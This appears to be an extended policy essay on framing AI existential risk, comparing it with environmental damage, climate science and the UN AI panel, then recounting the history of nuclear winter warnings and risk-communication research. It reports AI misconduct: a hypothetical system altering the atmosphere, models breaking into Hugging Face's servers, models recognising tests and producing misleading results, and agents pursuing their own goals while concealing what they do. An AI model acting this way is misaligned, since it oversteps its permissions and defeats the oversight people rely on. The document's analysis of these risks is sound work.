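Suppose a company tells an extremely capable AI system to carry out as many calculations as possible. The designers say nothing about air, water or temperature, because they take them for granted. More calculation requires more chips and electricity, so the system builds factories and power stations wherever it can. Most other ambitious goals would create a similar demand for energy and materials.

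All this equipment gives off heat and waste. The system might also change the atmosphere on purpose, for example by removing oxygen because it corrodes metal. Tallinn pointed out in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021) that machines can work in conditions that would kill a person, which is why people send robots into space and radioactive areas. If the changes went far enough, humans would die out without anyone intending to kill them. People have exterminated other species in much the same way, by turning their forests into farmland.

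In that interview Tallinn applied the same reasoning to almost every existential risk. He said an asteroid or a nuclear war would kill people by making their environment uninhabitable. He expected AI to do the same once it could carry out geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate on a planetary scale.

The weak point of the argument is that the system would need to control a great deal of industry, and people would have to fail to switch it off. Presenting the harm as a side effect explains why a machine might destroy people without hating them, but a sceptic can accept this and still doubt that any machine will acquire so much power.

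### What the frame gains

The environmental frame does deal with the objection that a machine would need sentience or human urges to be dangerous. The US Chamber of Commerce and Yann LeCun had raised this objection in different forms. Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, a system could ruin the atmosphere as a by-product without having sentience or human urges.

Comparing AI risk with environmental damage also suggests regulating it in familiar ways. Tallinn argued that the humans who take part in a company's decisions limit the harm it imposes on outsiders, which economists call an "externality", but that competition might push organisations to automate until no humans were left in the process. Governments already regulate pollution without having to prove that the polluter meant harm, and many require an environmental study before construction starts. An official who accepts the comparison could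 reasonably ask for tests before an AI system's release, which someone thinking about a race with China would be less likely to do.

Tallinn also found the environmental movement encouraging. He said it had fought companies over profits and pollution in the 1970s and 1980s and won, and he was confident that people worried about AI could learn from it. He credited the United Nations with fixing the ozone layer. A speaker can cite that example without blaming any country, but has to name an opponent when describing AI as a race.

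### What the frame risks

The word "environmental" already means something else in debates about AI, which makes it harder to present existential risk as environmental damage. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created, published its first report. The panel listed AI's environmental impacts as electricity and water consumption, greenhouse gases, pressure on minerals and electronic waste. It discussed loss of control in the same chapter, but as a failure of alignment.

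A minister who hears that AI is an environmental risk will probably think of data centres and naturally demand cleaner power and more efficient cooling. Those measures would do nothing about loss of control, because a misaligned system is equally dangerous whatever its power source. The physicist Hansson's *Is our embrace of AI naïve* (2026) opens with the 2023 statement on extinction under a headline about a possible "environmental disaster", so a reader who saw only the headline could easily think the article was about electricity.

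Environmental damage also tends to sound slow and reversible. People have cleaned up rivers, and the ozone layer, which Tallinn praised the UN for fixing, is recovering over decades. Officials who think of AI in these terms might expect to measure the first harm and then tighten the rules, but in Tallinn's scenario nobody would be left to repair the damage.

His expectation of unity looks doubtful too. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay published in 2026 by a climate campaigner, recalls that China refused binding climate targets for years and contributed to the collapse of the Copenhagen summit. The campaigner also points out that the United States has since withdrawn from global cooperation on climate, while China makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. Sharing an atmosphere did not stop countries from disagreeing about who should bear the cost of protecting it.

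Human rights also proved less of an obstacle than Tallinn feared. The UN panel has two members from China, and human rights is one of the seven areas its report covers. However, the members serve in a personal capacity, so the Chinese government did not have to endorse the report, and human rights could still be a bigger obstacle to a treaty.

Some critics would object to leaving rights out even if doing so helped. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) described an "illusion of neutrality" in warnings about extinction. A campaign against extinction looks impartial because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but they argued that such a campaign draws attention away from present harms and from questions about who holds power. They also thought it suited AI companies, because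 the companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. They complained that discussion of superintelligence leaves out the environmental damage from the energy used to pursue it.

This is a serious objection to Tallinn's plan, because he wanted to reach agreement by dropping a subject that his critics consider essential. But a narrow agreement could still be useful. Washington and Moscow signed nuclear arms treaties during the cold war without agreeing about human rights.

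### Who took it up?

A few other writers adopted the idea. Salon's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022) calls superintelligence "fundamentally" an environmental risk, because the arguments that AI could wipe out humanity also imply that it could destroy the whole biosphere. This gives people who care about other species a reason to worry. The article argues for action by multiplying a possibly small probability by an enormous loss, a kind of calculation that Loi and colleagues reject as false precision. In November 2023 the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2023) presented the same idea to computer scientists in a webinar, *AI risk as a global environmental problem*.

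Tallinn used the environmental frame only some of the time. In the 2019 interview, when Palladium's editor mentioned environmentally destructive chemicals as a possible model for regulating AI, Tallinn instead suggested that governments prepare to regulate concentrated computing power as they regulate nuclear materials. By 2021 he had come to like describing AI as delegation, in which companies and armies hand decisions to a machine for the same reasons that managers hand them to employees, and every manager knows that this can go wrong. He called that description fairly neutral and "not very science fictiony".

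There is little sign that governments adopted the side-effect framing, and the UN panel's vocabulary suggests that they would now struggle to adopt it. The framing is still useful for explaining the risk, because an adviser who is asked why a machine would want to kill anyone can describe extinction as a by-product without using the word "environmental".

### From a comparison to a scientific panel

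Hassabis made the climate comparison in October 2023, a week before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. In *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis* (Milmo, 2023), he told the Guardian that countries had taken too long to coordinate on climate change and were living with the consequences, and that the world must not delay in responding to the risks of AI.

He suggested that oversight could start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. He also wanted an AI counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman had already called for a panel like the IPCC.

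Hassabis suggested that people should be as concerned about AI as they are about the climate, and separately that governments should copy a particular way of organising scientific advice. But Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023) quotes him as saying that no existing model was "directly applicable" and that AI systems did not yet pose the risk. The headlines mentioned only the comparison with climate change. A commentator at the law firm Foley & Lardner called it hyperbole, joked that Hassabis might be angling for a raise, and told readers to enjoy the AI revolution.

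Governments accepted the institution more readily. At Bletchley, they commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, led by Yoshua Bengio. According to Bengio's *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, over 70 experts contributed to the interim version of May 2024, including 32 nominated by countries. The experts summarised research and, as the governments had asked, made no policy recommendations.

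The first full edition came out in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. At its presentation, Bengio warned that the race between technology companies could have "harmful" effects (Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025)). A second edition followed in February 2026.

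Between the two editions, the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution in August 2025 creating the UN panel, a permanent body that is to produce annual reports on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its members serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, and Bengio co-chairs it with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The panel is not allowed to assess military uses of AI, so it cannot advise on autonomous weapons or a military arms race.

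| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Founded in 1988 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summaries for policymakers | No | No |
| Full reports | Every six to seven years | January 2025 and February 2026 | Every year, after a preliminary report in July 2026 |

The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is very nearly how the IPCC describes its own work. The shared wording is good evidence that officials borrowed the IPCC model, but not that they got the idea from Hassabis. Others had proposed it before him, and governments would normally begin negotiating a summit commitment more than a week in advance.

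Governments also changed the IPCC model when they set up the UN's AI panel. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a dispute over how independent the panel's experts should be. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators couldn't agree on the panel's working methods, so the resolution left them vague. Unlike the IPCC, the panel has no assembly of member states to settle them.

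Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the findings later. The UN's AI panel is more independent because it can publish without their permission, but governments can also ignore it without contradicting themselves. Oweke doubts that the panel will be fully independent of industry, since four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

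### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

AI develops much faster than the climate changes. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double ten times over the IPCC's shorter, six-year cycle, growing about a thousandfold. An AI panel that copied the IPCC's timetable would publish findings about systems that companies had long since replaced.

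The General Assembly allowed for this by letting the UN panel publish short briefs between its annual reports. In the first, published on 21 September 2026, the panel assessed how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and the opportunity to do so had come together in a real system. The experts did not predict a severe loss of control. They thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but they were more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Oweke points out that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than a full report. The panel has therefore given up some reliability for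 speed.

The danger from AI is also harder to measure than carbon dioxide, partly because some AI models can recognise a test and produce misleading results. The UN panel adds that companies design most of the safety tests for their own systems and that government experts mainly see the data developers choose to share. Computing power is easier to track. Tallinn argued in 2019 that satellites could detect large concentrations of it, much as they already help people find illegal logging. But the amount a company owns indicates what it could build, not whether the result will be safe.

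Even a good measurement can mislead the public. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, says the target of limiting warming to 1.5°C gave advocates something to hold governments to, but also came to be wrongly seen as a point after which all was lost. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that this was not the case. The essay warns that people could come to see the date when artificial general intelligence arrives in the same way.

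Climate scientists also agree with one another far more than AI experts do. In May 2024 Computer Weekly reported that contributors to the interim safety report disagreed about the likelihood of extreme risks such as loss of control. The UN panel calls its 2026 report a "broad consensus" but does not expect every member to endorse every point. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes don't. That finding is significant, but experts can agree on it more easily than on the chance of a catastrophe.

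Some support came from China, where a Fudan University commentary praised the panel's experts for reaching a high degree of consensus across countries in a very short time. Tallinn had hoped that a shared danger would make such agreement possible, but this agreement came from a scientific assessment that covered rights, jobs and many other subjects besides survival.

Governments could in principle regulate a handful of AI developers more easily than billions of greenhouse gas emitters. Fossil fuels are "so entangled in our world economy", as a guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking put it, that almost everyone has a stake in them. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most advanced AI. According to the UN panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13.

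But AI companies can make a much more attractive case for going faster than fossil fuel companies could. As the climate campaigner observes, nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. The AI industry is also divided. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A listener therefore can't judge the warnings by whether the speaker works in the industry. Hassabis, for example, was running one of the companies he wanted governments to oversee when he made his comparison.

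Climate change is politically divisive, and comparing AI with it brings some of that division into the debate about AI. Oweke notes that even the IPCC's approval meetings have become harder as climate politics has grown more bitter. Listeners who think scientists exaggerated global warming may conclude that they are exaggerating about AI too. Those who think climate policy has failed may take the comparison to mean that global cooperation is hopeless.

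### Copying the institution without the comparison

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has talked about AI in language that would fit a climate summit. When the panel published its report, he said, "We can no longer say we did not know," and told governments not to wait (UN News (2026)). At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, he asked for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Participants called for advanced AI to be kept under human control and asked for shared computing power for poorer countries (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Developing countries have long made a similar bargain in climate talks, where they ask richer ones for money and technology.

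Barbados produced official statements, the first step of policy uptake. The UN panel is a new institution, the second step, but it cannot bind anyone. Guterres is leaving office after ten years, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says he is leaving at a critical moment. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

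There is much less evidence that the climate comparison persuades anyone. The campaigner recalls in the essay that climate advocates spent years on better graphs and frightening forecasts, and found that constant talk of doom often produced denial and helplessness. At the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the campaigner heard the loudest applause for a speech about AI's effects on children. That is one person's impression of one meeting, and controlled experiments with climate messages are a better guide to how the public reacts.

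When the panel's own experts looked for safeguards after the Hugging Face incident, they hardly needed the climate comparison. They turned to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where people already report accidents and submit to independent checks. A government can likewise fund a yearly scientific assessment of AI without asking people to feel about AI as they do about the climate. An adviser whose minister distrusts climate policy would do better to compare AI with air safety.

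## What did scientists gain and lose by warning of nuclear winter?

In 1983 five American scientists calculated that smoke from a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the Earth. Researchers warned governments that this sudden change in the climate could wipe out humanity. Richard Turco, one of the five, named it "nuclear winter", and another, the astronomer Carl Sagan, took the idea to magazine readers, television audiences and Congress. Sagan had advantages that people warning about AI have mostly lacked. The weapons already existed, his group could calculate the damage, and a large protest movement wanted fewer nuclear weapons.

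### How smoke could cause a winter

The idea of nuclear winter came partly from observations of Mars. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, recalled that a dust storm covered the planet when the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived in 1971. The dust absorbed sunlight, which warmed the upper air and left the ground much colder than usual. Sagan and his colleagues applied the same reasoning to volcanic eruptions on Earth and calculated a cooling of a fraction of a degree, close to what people had measured. Research that blamed the dinosaurs' extinction on airborne dust from an asteroid impact also supported the idea.

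The peace movement helped lead scientists to include smoke in their estimates of nuclear war's effects. According to Martin's *Nuclear winter: science and politics*, the editors of Ambio, a Swedish environmental journal, planned a special issue on nuclear war while peace activism was growing, and asked the chemist Paul Crutzen to cover the atmosphere. In 1982 Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would produce enormous amounts of smoke.

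A bomb that explodes in the air above a city starts fires over a wide area. If there is enough fuel and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air and drives soot upwards. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight heats the soot, which makes it rise further. The ground below gets less light and cools, so crops fail and people starve, even in countries that took no part in the war.

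Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, worked through dozens of possible wars. Their baseline was a war of 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of that falling on cities and industry. One megaton equals a million tons of TNT, and Sagan put all the bombs of the Second World War at about two. For many wars of several thousand megatons, the group found that daylight could fall to a few per cent of normal and that land temperatures could reach between -15°C and -25°C. Those are the temperatures people would experience, so the drop from an ordinary summer would be even larger. In the baseline war, the land was at about -20°C a month after the explosions and stayed colder than normal for 300 days, according to Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*

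The group also simulated a war of only 100 megatons, less than one per cent of the world's arsenals, with every bomb aimed at a city. The cold and dark were almost as severe, because the amount of smoke depends on what burns, and extra smoke makes little difference once most of the light is blocked. The result mattered politically because it implied that even much smaller arsenals could cause a catastrophe.

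### Sagan's campaign

Sagan announced the findings on 30 October 1983 in Parade, a Sunday magazine. The article reached 10 million Americans, according to NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation*. He told them that a nuclear war would destroy civilisation and that there was "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". He admitted that nobody could test the theory by experiment and that his group might have left out something important. But with billions of lives at stake, he asked whether it was more cautious to assume that things would turn out better than calculated or worse.

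The next day, Halloween, Sagan opened a conference of scientists and reporters in Washington by saying he wished his findings were only a ghost story (Fellman, in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*). The paper did not appear in the journal Science until 23 December, almost eight weeks after the Parade article. More than 100 scientists had already examined the work, but critics could easily complain that the Parade article had come first.

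For the campaign, Sagan worked with a public relations firm and prepared presentations for a tour of universities (Knoblauch, 2014). On 20 November he reached tens of millions of viewers when he joined a discussion on ABC after *The Day After*, a television drama about nuclear war. He compared the superpowers to two enemies with thousands of matches in a room awash with petrol (Retro Report). The timing also helped. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical account, quotes one of the people behind the publicity, who thought that reporters back from the American invasion of Grenada needed something else to write about.

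Sagan made a more specific case to officials and diplomats in his *Foreign Affairs* article (1983), where he argued for cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size. He estimated that nuclear winter became possible at between 500 and 2,000 warheads. The superpowers had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons, so even cutting to the higher figure meant scrapping about 96 per cent of them.

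This threshold gave negotiators a number to aim for, which most warnings about AI don't provide. It also tied the case for disarmament to a scientific estimate. If other researchers found that the cooling would be milder, opponents could say that the case had weakened, although there were many other reasons to have fewer nuclear weapons.

### Pressure on the scientists

Three members of Turco's group worked for NASA, which threatened to withdraw their research money to avoid antagonising President Ronald Reagan's administration, according to *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019). For that study, researchers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security interviewed seven people who had helped develop or publicise the theory. One, then a NASA contractor, remembered a NASA administrator calling him the night before a conference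 in 1982 and telling him not to present his findings. Another said the Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the Pentagon, withdrew his grant because the work "supported nuclear winter theory".

These accounts are anonymous memories of events more than 30 years earlier. Scouras and colleagues found that the Defense Nuclear Agency itself, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation all paid for some nuclear winter studies in the 1980s, so the pressure probably fell on particular people. But a few such cases can frighten many others, and one interviewee described a constant fear among researchers that they would lose their budgets if they worked on the subject.

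Some government scientists privately agreed with Turco's group. In August 1983, researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, finished an internal study of a war with about 6,300 warheads. They found that smoke could cut sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere by 90 per cent or more and cool the middle of continents by up to 30°C. They stressed how uncertain these figures were, but described them as broadly in line with those of Turco's group. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains government records, published the study decades later, and Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) reprints the Archive's account.

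The laboratory's founder, the physicist Edward Teller, became the theory's best-known opponent while promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield. He called Sagan a "propagandizer", but his scientific objection was narrower. He argued that there were too many uncertainties to know what would happen, and conceded in the journal Nature that nobody had ruled nuclear winter out.

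Sagan's fame drew attention to the warning but also made it easier to dismiss. An interviewee told Schoch-Spana and colleagues that having Sagan as the face of nuclear winter "automatically made people suspect it", because he was already known as an opponent of nuclear weapons. Fellow scientists also resented his use of celebrity for advocacy, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. Critics have since treated Dario Amodei's warnings about AI similarly. Younger researchers had more to lose than Sagan, and one interviewee thought it "suicidal" for a junior scientist to speak out on nuclear policy.

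Critics also accused the scientists of choosing extreme scenarios, a charge that is stronger against some of them than others. Turco's assumption of 5,000 megatons was ordinary at the time, since the Livermore researchers used 5,300 and several government studies had considered as many as 10,000. But the biologist Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues, who wrote a companion paper on plants and animals, chose 10,000 megatons because they "wished to impress decision-makers" with the long-term effects. That admission gave sceptical officials good reason to wonder what else Ehrlich's group had chosen for effect.

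### Nuclear autumn and the Kuwait fires

Turco's group made the first calculation with a crude one-dimensional model, which tracks how conditions change with height but not from place to place. Critics complained that it ignored climate feedbacks and poorly estimated how much smoke the rain would remove. Over the next eight years, more than 25 researchers in four countries carried out 11 full studies, many with better models. Most found less drastic but still serious effects.

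The most damaging reassessment came from two climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who wrote in Foreign Affairs in 1986 that "nuclear autumn" would be a better name. They expected a nuclear war to damage the climate badly, but thought the cooling was extremely unlikely to end humanity. Mass starvation was still possible under their milder forecast, because a cold summer can ruin harvests without any frost. But Sagan had publicly warned of extinction, and readers who saw scientists withdraw that claim could easily conclude that the whole theory was wrong.

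The original group thought it had hardly retreated. In *Climate and Smoke*, published in January 1990, Turco, Toon and colleagues reviewed the research since 1983 and found that corrections to the theory had largely cancelled out, leaving "relatively minor changes" in the predicted effects. Eleven days later the New York Times ran an article headlined "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back", which *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* cites.

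In January 1991, during the crisis over Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, Sagan and Turco made a forecast that people could check. They warned that smoke from burning oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt the weather and harvests in southern Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke blocked the sun near the fires and cooled the region by several degrees, but most of it stayed in the lower atmosphere, and southern Asia did not suffer the disruption they had warned of. Sagan later admitted the mistake in print.

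The Kuwait oil fires did not refute nuclear winter, because scattered oil wells burn differently from a city in a firestorm. The fires showed that soot could cool the ground, as the theory predicted. The forecast was wrong about how high the smoke would rise, which is still the most important point of disagreement among researchers. But the public could see what happened in Kuwait and had no nuclear winter to observe, so the failed forecast hurt Sagan's credibility more than its scientific importance justified.

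### What scientists think now

Research almost stopped in the mid-1990s and resumed in 2007 with studies of a war between India and Pakistan. Brian Toon, from the original group, worked on the first of these with the climatologist Alan Robock and others. They estimated that such a war would cool the world by about 1.25°C for several years and cut rainfall by a tenth. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia would cool it by seven to eight degrees and cut rain and snow by 45 per cent. The results still supported the main idea, and they came from three-dimensional models with oceans, which tested it much more rigorously than the 1983 work had.

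In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, studied the same India–Pakistan war as an earlier group and used the same climate model, but none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. They had modelled the fires separately and found that little soot reached the upper atmosphere. Robock and Toon objected that the modelled fire was not typical of a dense city, which would have more to burn. In 2020 Livermore researchers used a similar method and found more cooling than Los Alamos had, but for a shorter time than the earlier group had predicted.

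Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university scientists tend to find severe effects, while the weapons laboratories, which benefit from spending on nuclear arms, play them down. The laboratories do have that incentive, but it cannot fully explain the difference, because scientists at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, found substantial cooling in both 1983 and 2020.

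In June 2025 the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, an independent review ordered by the US Congress. The review committee did no modelling of its own. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles, and that countries would more plausibly use about half their weapons than all of them. It proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. At the launch, the speakers recommended studying the whole "realm of possible outcomes" and concentrating less on extreme cases (Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*).

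Researchers largely agree that the climate would cool substantially if a great deal of soot reached the stratosphere, but they disagree about whether it would get there. The National Academies committee found that uncertainty was greatest about how cities would burn and how people would respond to the damage. Since each step depends on the one before, the uncertainty accumulates, and nobody can reliably estimate how many people would starve.

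A separate United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027, the UN's first study of the subject since 1988. Scientists are also trying to connect the findings to policy. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (November 2026) collects papers from a workshop in Stockholm where people from several disciplines discussed how the science should inform decisions about global risks.

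### Did the warning change nuclear policy?

Congress responded mainly by asking for more information. It held hearings in 1984 and 1985, where Sagan testified, and ordered the Pentagon to review the science and its consequences for policy. Dissatisfied with the result, it asked for another report in 1986. It also required the administration to discuss joint research with the Soviet Union. Sagan got official attention and some research money, but no limit on weapons. Knoblauch calls Congress "largely unresponsive" and names only one supportive senator, William Proxmire of Wisconsin.

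In its report of March 1985, the Pentagon accepted Sagan's description of the problem and used it to support its existing policy. It wrote that possible effects on the climate "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war, and that the way to prevent it was to go on deterring the Soviet Union. It rejected the idea that fear of a nuclear winter would restrain Soviet leaders, since nobody could know what those leaders believed.

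Reagan similarly used nuclear winter as another argument for SDI, which he had already announced seven months before the Parade article. In February 1985 he spoke publicly about the subject and recalled that a volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century had brought snow in July, according to Retro Report. The National Security Archive (2022) notes that he called nuclear winter "theoretically possible".

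Even the officials responsible for civil defence had done little. In September 1985 a report written for the Pentagon raised doubts about whether existing plans would work in a nuclear winter. A spokesman for the federal emergency agency admitted to the Los Angeles Times (*Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*) that the agency had not examined the long-range effects.

The Soviet government embraced the theory in public. Leon Gouré, a political scientist who testified to Congress in 1984, said Soviet sources drew only one conclusion from it, that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no sign that the theory had affected Soviet military doctrine. In a December 1984 assessment, made public in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, American intelligence analysts wrote that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately thought.

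Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power three months later, provides the best evidence for those who think the warning mattered. In an interview in 2000, he said that models of nuclear winter by Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to act. Schoch-Spana and colleagues write that he also told Reagan this at a meeting in 1988, but they do not quote a record of the meeting. The interview is direct testimony from the person who made the decisions. However, he gave it more than a decade later, after he had retired, and he had reason to present his choices as moral ones. He also did not say which decision would have been different without the models.

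The dates of the treaties suggest that the nuclear winter theory played a limited role. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force in June 1988, although Schoch-Spana and colleagues say that the two countries ratified it the year before that meeting. Reagan had proposed its main idea, getting rid of a whole class of missiles, in November 1981, before Crutzen and Birks had published anything on smoke. The theory therefore cannot explain the proposal, though it might help to explain why Gorbachev accepted it.

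The treaties did not follow Sagan's numbers either. The 1987 treaty did not limit long-range arsenals. The next one, signed in July 1991, allowed each side 6,000 long-range warheads by its counting rules, six times Sagan's upper threshold for the two countries together. If his argument had shaped the negotiations, the treaties would probably have reflected his threshold. Gorbachev also had a strong economic reason to cut military spending.

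Historians disagree about how much the warnings influenced policy. Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history of the subject, concluded that nuclear winter did little to shape it. Paul Rubinson finds more influence in the Soviet Union, where the dissident Vladimir Brodsky and his peace group used the theory to criticise their government for hiding the danger. The authorities tried Brodsky for "aggravated hooliganism", but Rubinson thinks some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, did listen. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the theory significantly affected arms reductions, which seems the fairest verdict on the treaties.

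Scouras and colleagues think official interest in nuclear winter faded mainly because the Cold War ended. But by their own count, new studies peaked soon after 1983 and had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The other reasons they mention are the impractical remedies, the mixing of science with politics, and the uncertainty that researchers could not resolve. Those problems were present from the start, so they fit the early decline better.

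### What the Johns Hopkins study recommends

Schoch-Spana and colleagues studied nuclear winter to learn how to warn people about global catastrophic biological risks, such as a pandemic severe enough to threaten humanity as a whole. In 2017 they interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries, including biologists, historians of plague and specialists in existential risk. The following year they interviewed 20 others who had been among the first to warn about nuclear winter (seven), bioterrorism (seven) or climate change (six).

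The 44 experts did not share a definition of a global catastrophic biological risk. Most thought of the Black Death or the 1918 influenza, while those who followed biotechnology worried more about engineered germs. Several said the term meant little in poorer countries, where children were already dying of malaria and tuberculosis, and one said it had a "first-world problem quality". Schoch-Spana and colleagues suggested talking about pandemics instead, and pointing out that better disease surveillance also helps with ordinary outbreaks.

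Warning about bioterrorism was the clearest success of the three historical cases. Donald Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded a centre at Johns Hopkins in 1998 to draw attention to the threat of bioterrorism. He and others ran exercises for officials, including a simulated smallpox attack called Dark Winter. One advocate carried a bottle of harmless white powder to show politicians how easily anthrax could pass through security, and Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax could endanger a city. Advocates described their method as "hurt 'em and heal 'em", which meant frightening the audience and then telling it what to do.

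Even so, many politicians paid little attention until 2001. One advocate had struggled to get meetings with senior congressional staff, but on 12 September, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, members of Congress were calling. Letters containing anthrax followed within weeks and killed five people. Congress passed laws in 2004 and 2006 to speed up vaccine and drug development and support preparations for an attack. In Kingdon's terms, the attacks opened a policy window, and Henderson's colleagues had proposals ready. One interviewee thought the anthrax letters had done more than any of his own efforts.

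Climate scientists also needed an event to get attention. James Hansen of NASA published evidence of warming in 1981, but newspapers took little notice until he told Congress in the unusually hot summer of 1988 that the greenhouse effect had arrived. Coverage rose sharply, then fell when the weather cooled. Unlike the people who warned about bioterrorism, climate scientists faced an industry with a great deal to lose. Researchers collected 224 publications on climate change from conservative American think tanks between 1990 and 1997, and 159 of them tried to discredit the case for it. Interviewees found that people responded better to local costs and practical steps than to distant catastrophe.

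The nuclear winter interviewees disagreed about whether a threat to the whole planet had moved people. One remembered that delegates at the United Nations in 1989 fell into a chilled silence when they learned that a war between the superpowers could ruin countries that had nothing to do with it. Another thought the public cared more about bombs falling on Boston or New York, and that adding nuclear winter to the horrors of nuclear war was "gilding the lily". Both could be right, since the danger was new to diplomats from neutral countries, while Americans in target cities already knew that a nuclear war could kill them.

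From all this, Schoch-Spana and colleagues drew several pieces of advice:

- Make the danger tangible, with a specific scenario and a link to current events.
- Present it as solvable, and give people something to do.
- Use moderate scenarios as well as the worst case, because extreme ones can make people feel helpless.
- Appeal to the listener's own interests as well as to humanity's.
- Publish in several peer-reviewed journals before going to the public, but do not wait for every scientist to agree.
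- Choose good communicators and have them disclose their political views.

The advice is sensible, and following most of it would have spared Sagan trouble. But the evidence for it is weaker than 64 interviews might suggest. The 20 people interviewed about the historical cases were describing their own campaigns, and nobody compared listeners who heard a moderate scenario with similar listeners who heard an extreme one. The authors also worked at the successor to Henderson's centre, so one of their three cases was partly a history of their own institution.

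The bioterrorism case is evidence against the advice on moderation. Dark Winter was an alarming scenario, and interviewees remembered it as one of their most influential efforts. Its remedy may have distinguished it from Sagan's Parade article. Officials could respond to the exercise by ordering vaccine, which threatened nobody's career or strategy, whereas Sagan was asking the superpowers to give up nearly all their nuclear weapons. A milder forecast would not have made them much more willing to agree.

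## How did asteroid researchers overcome ridicule and win public money?

Asteroid researchers warned of a disaster much like nuclear winter, caused by dust instead of smoke. But they asked governments for telescopes, which cost little and didn't threaten anyone's military strategy. Even so, NASA, the American space agency, didn't firmly promise to search for dangerous asteroids until 18 years after the discovery that made the danger credible.

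### The giggle factor

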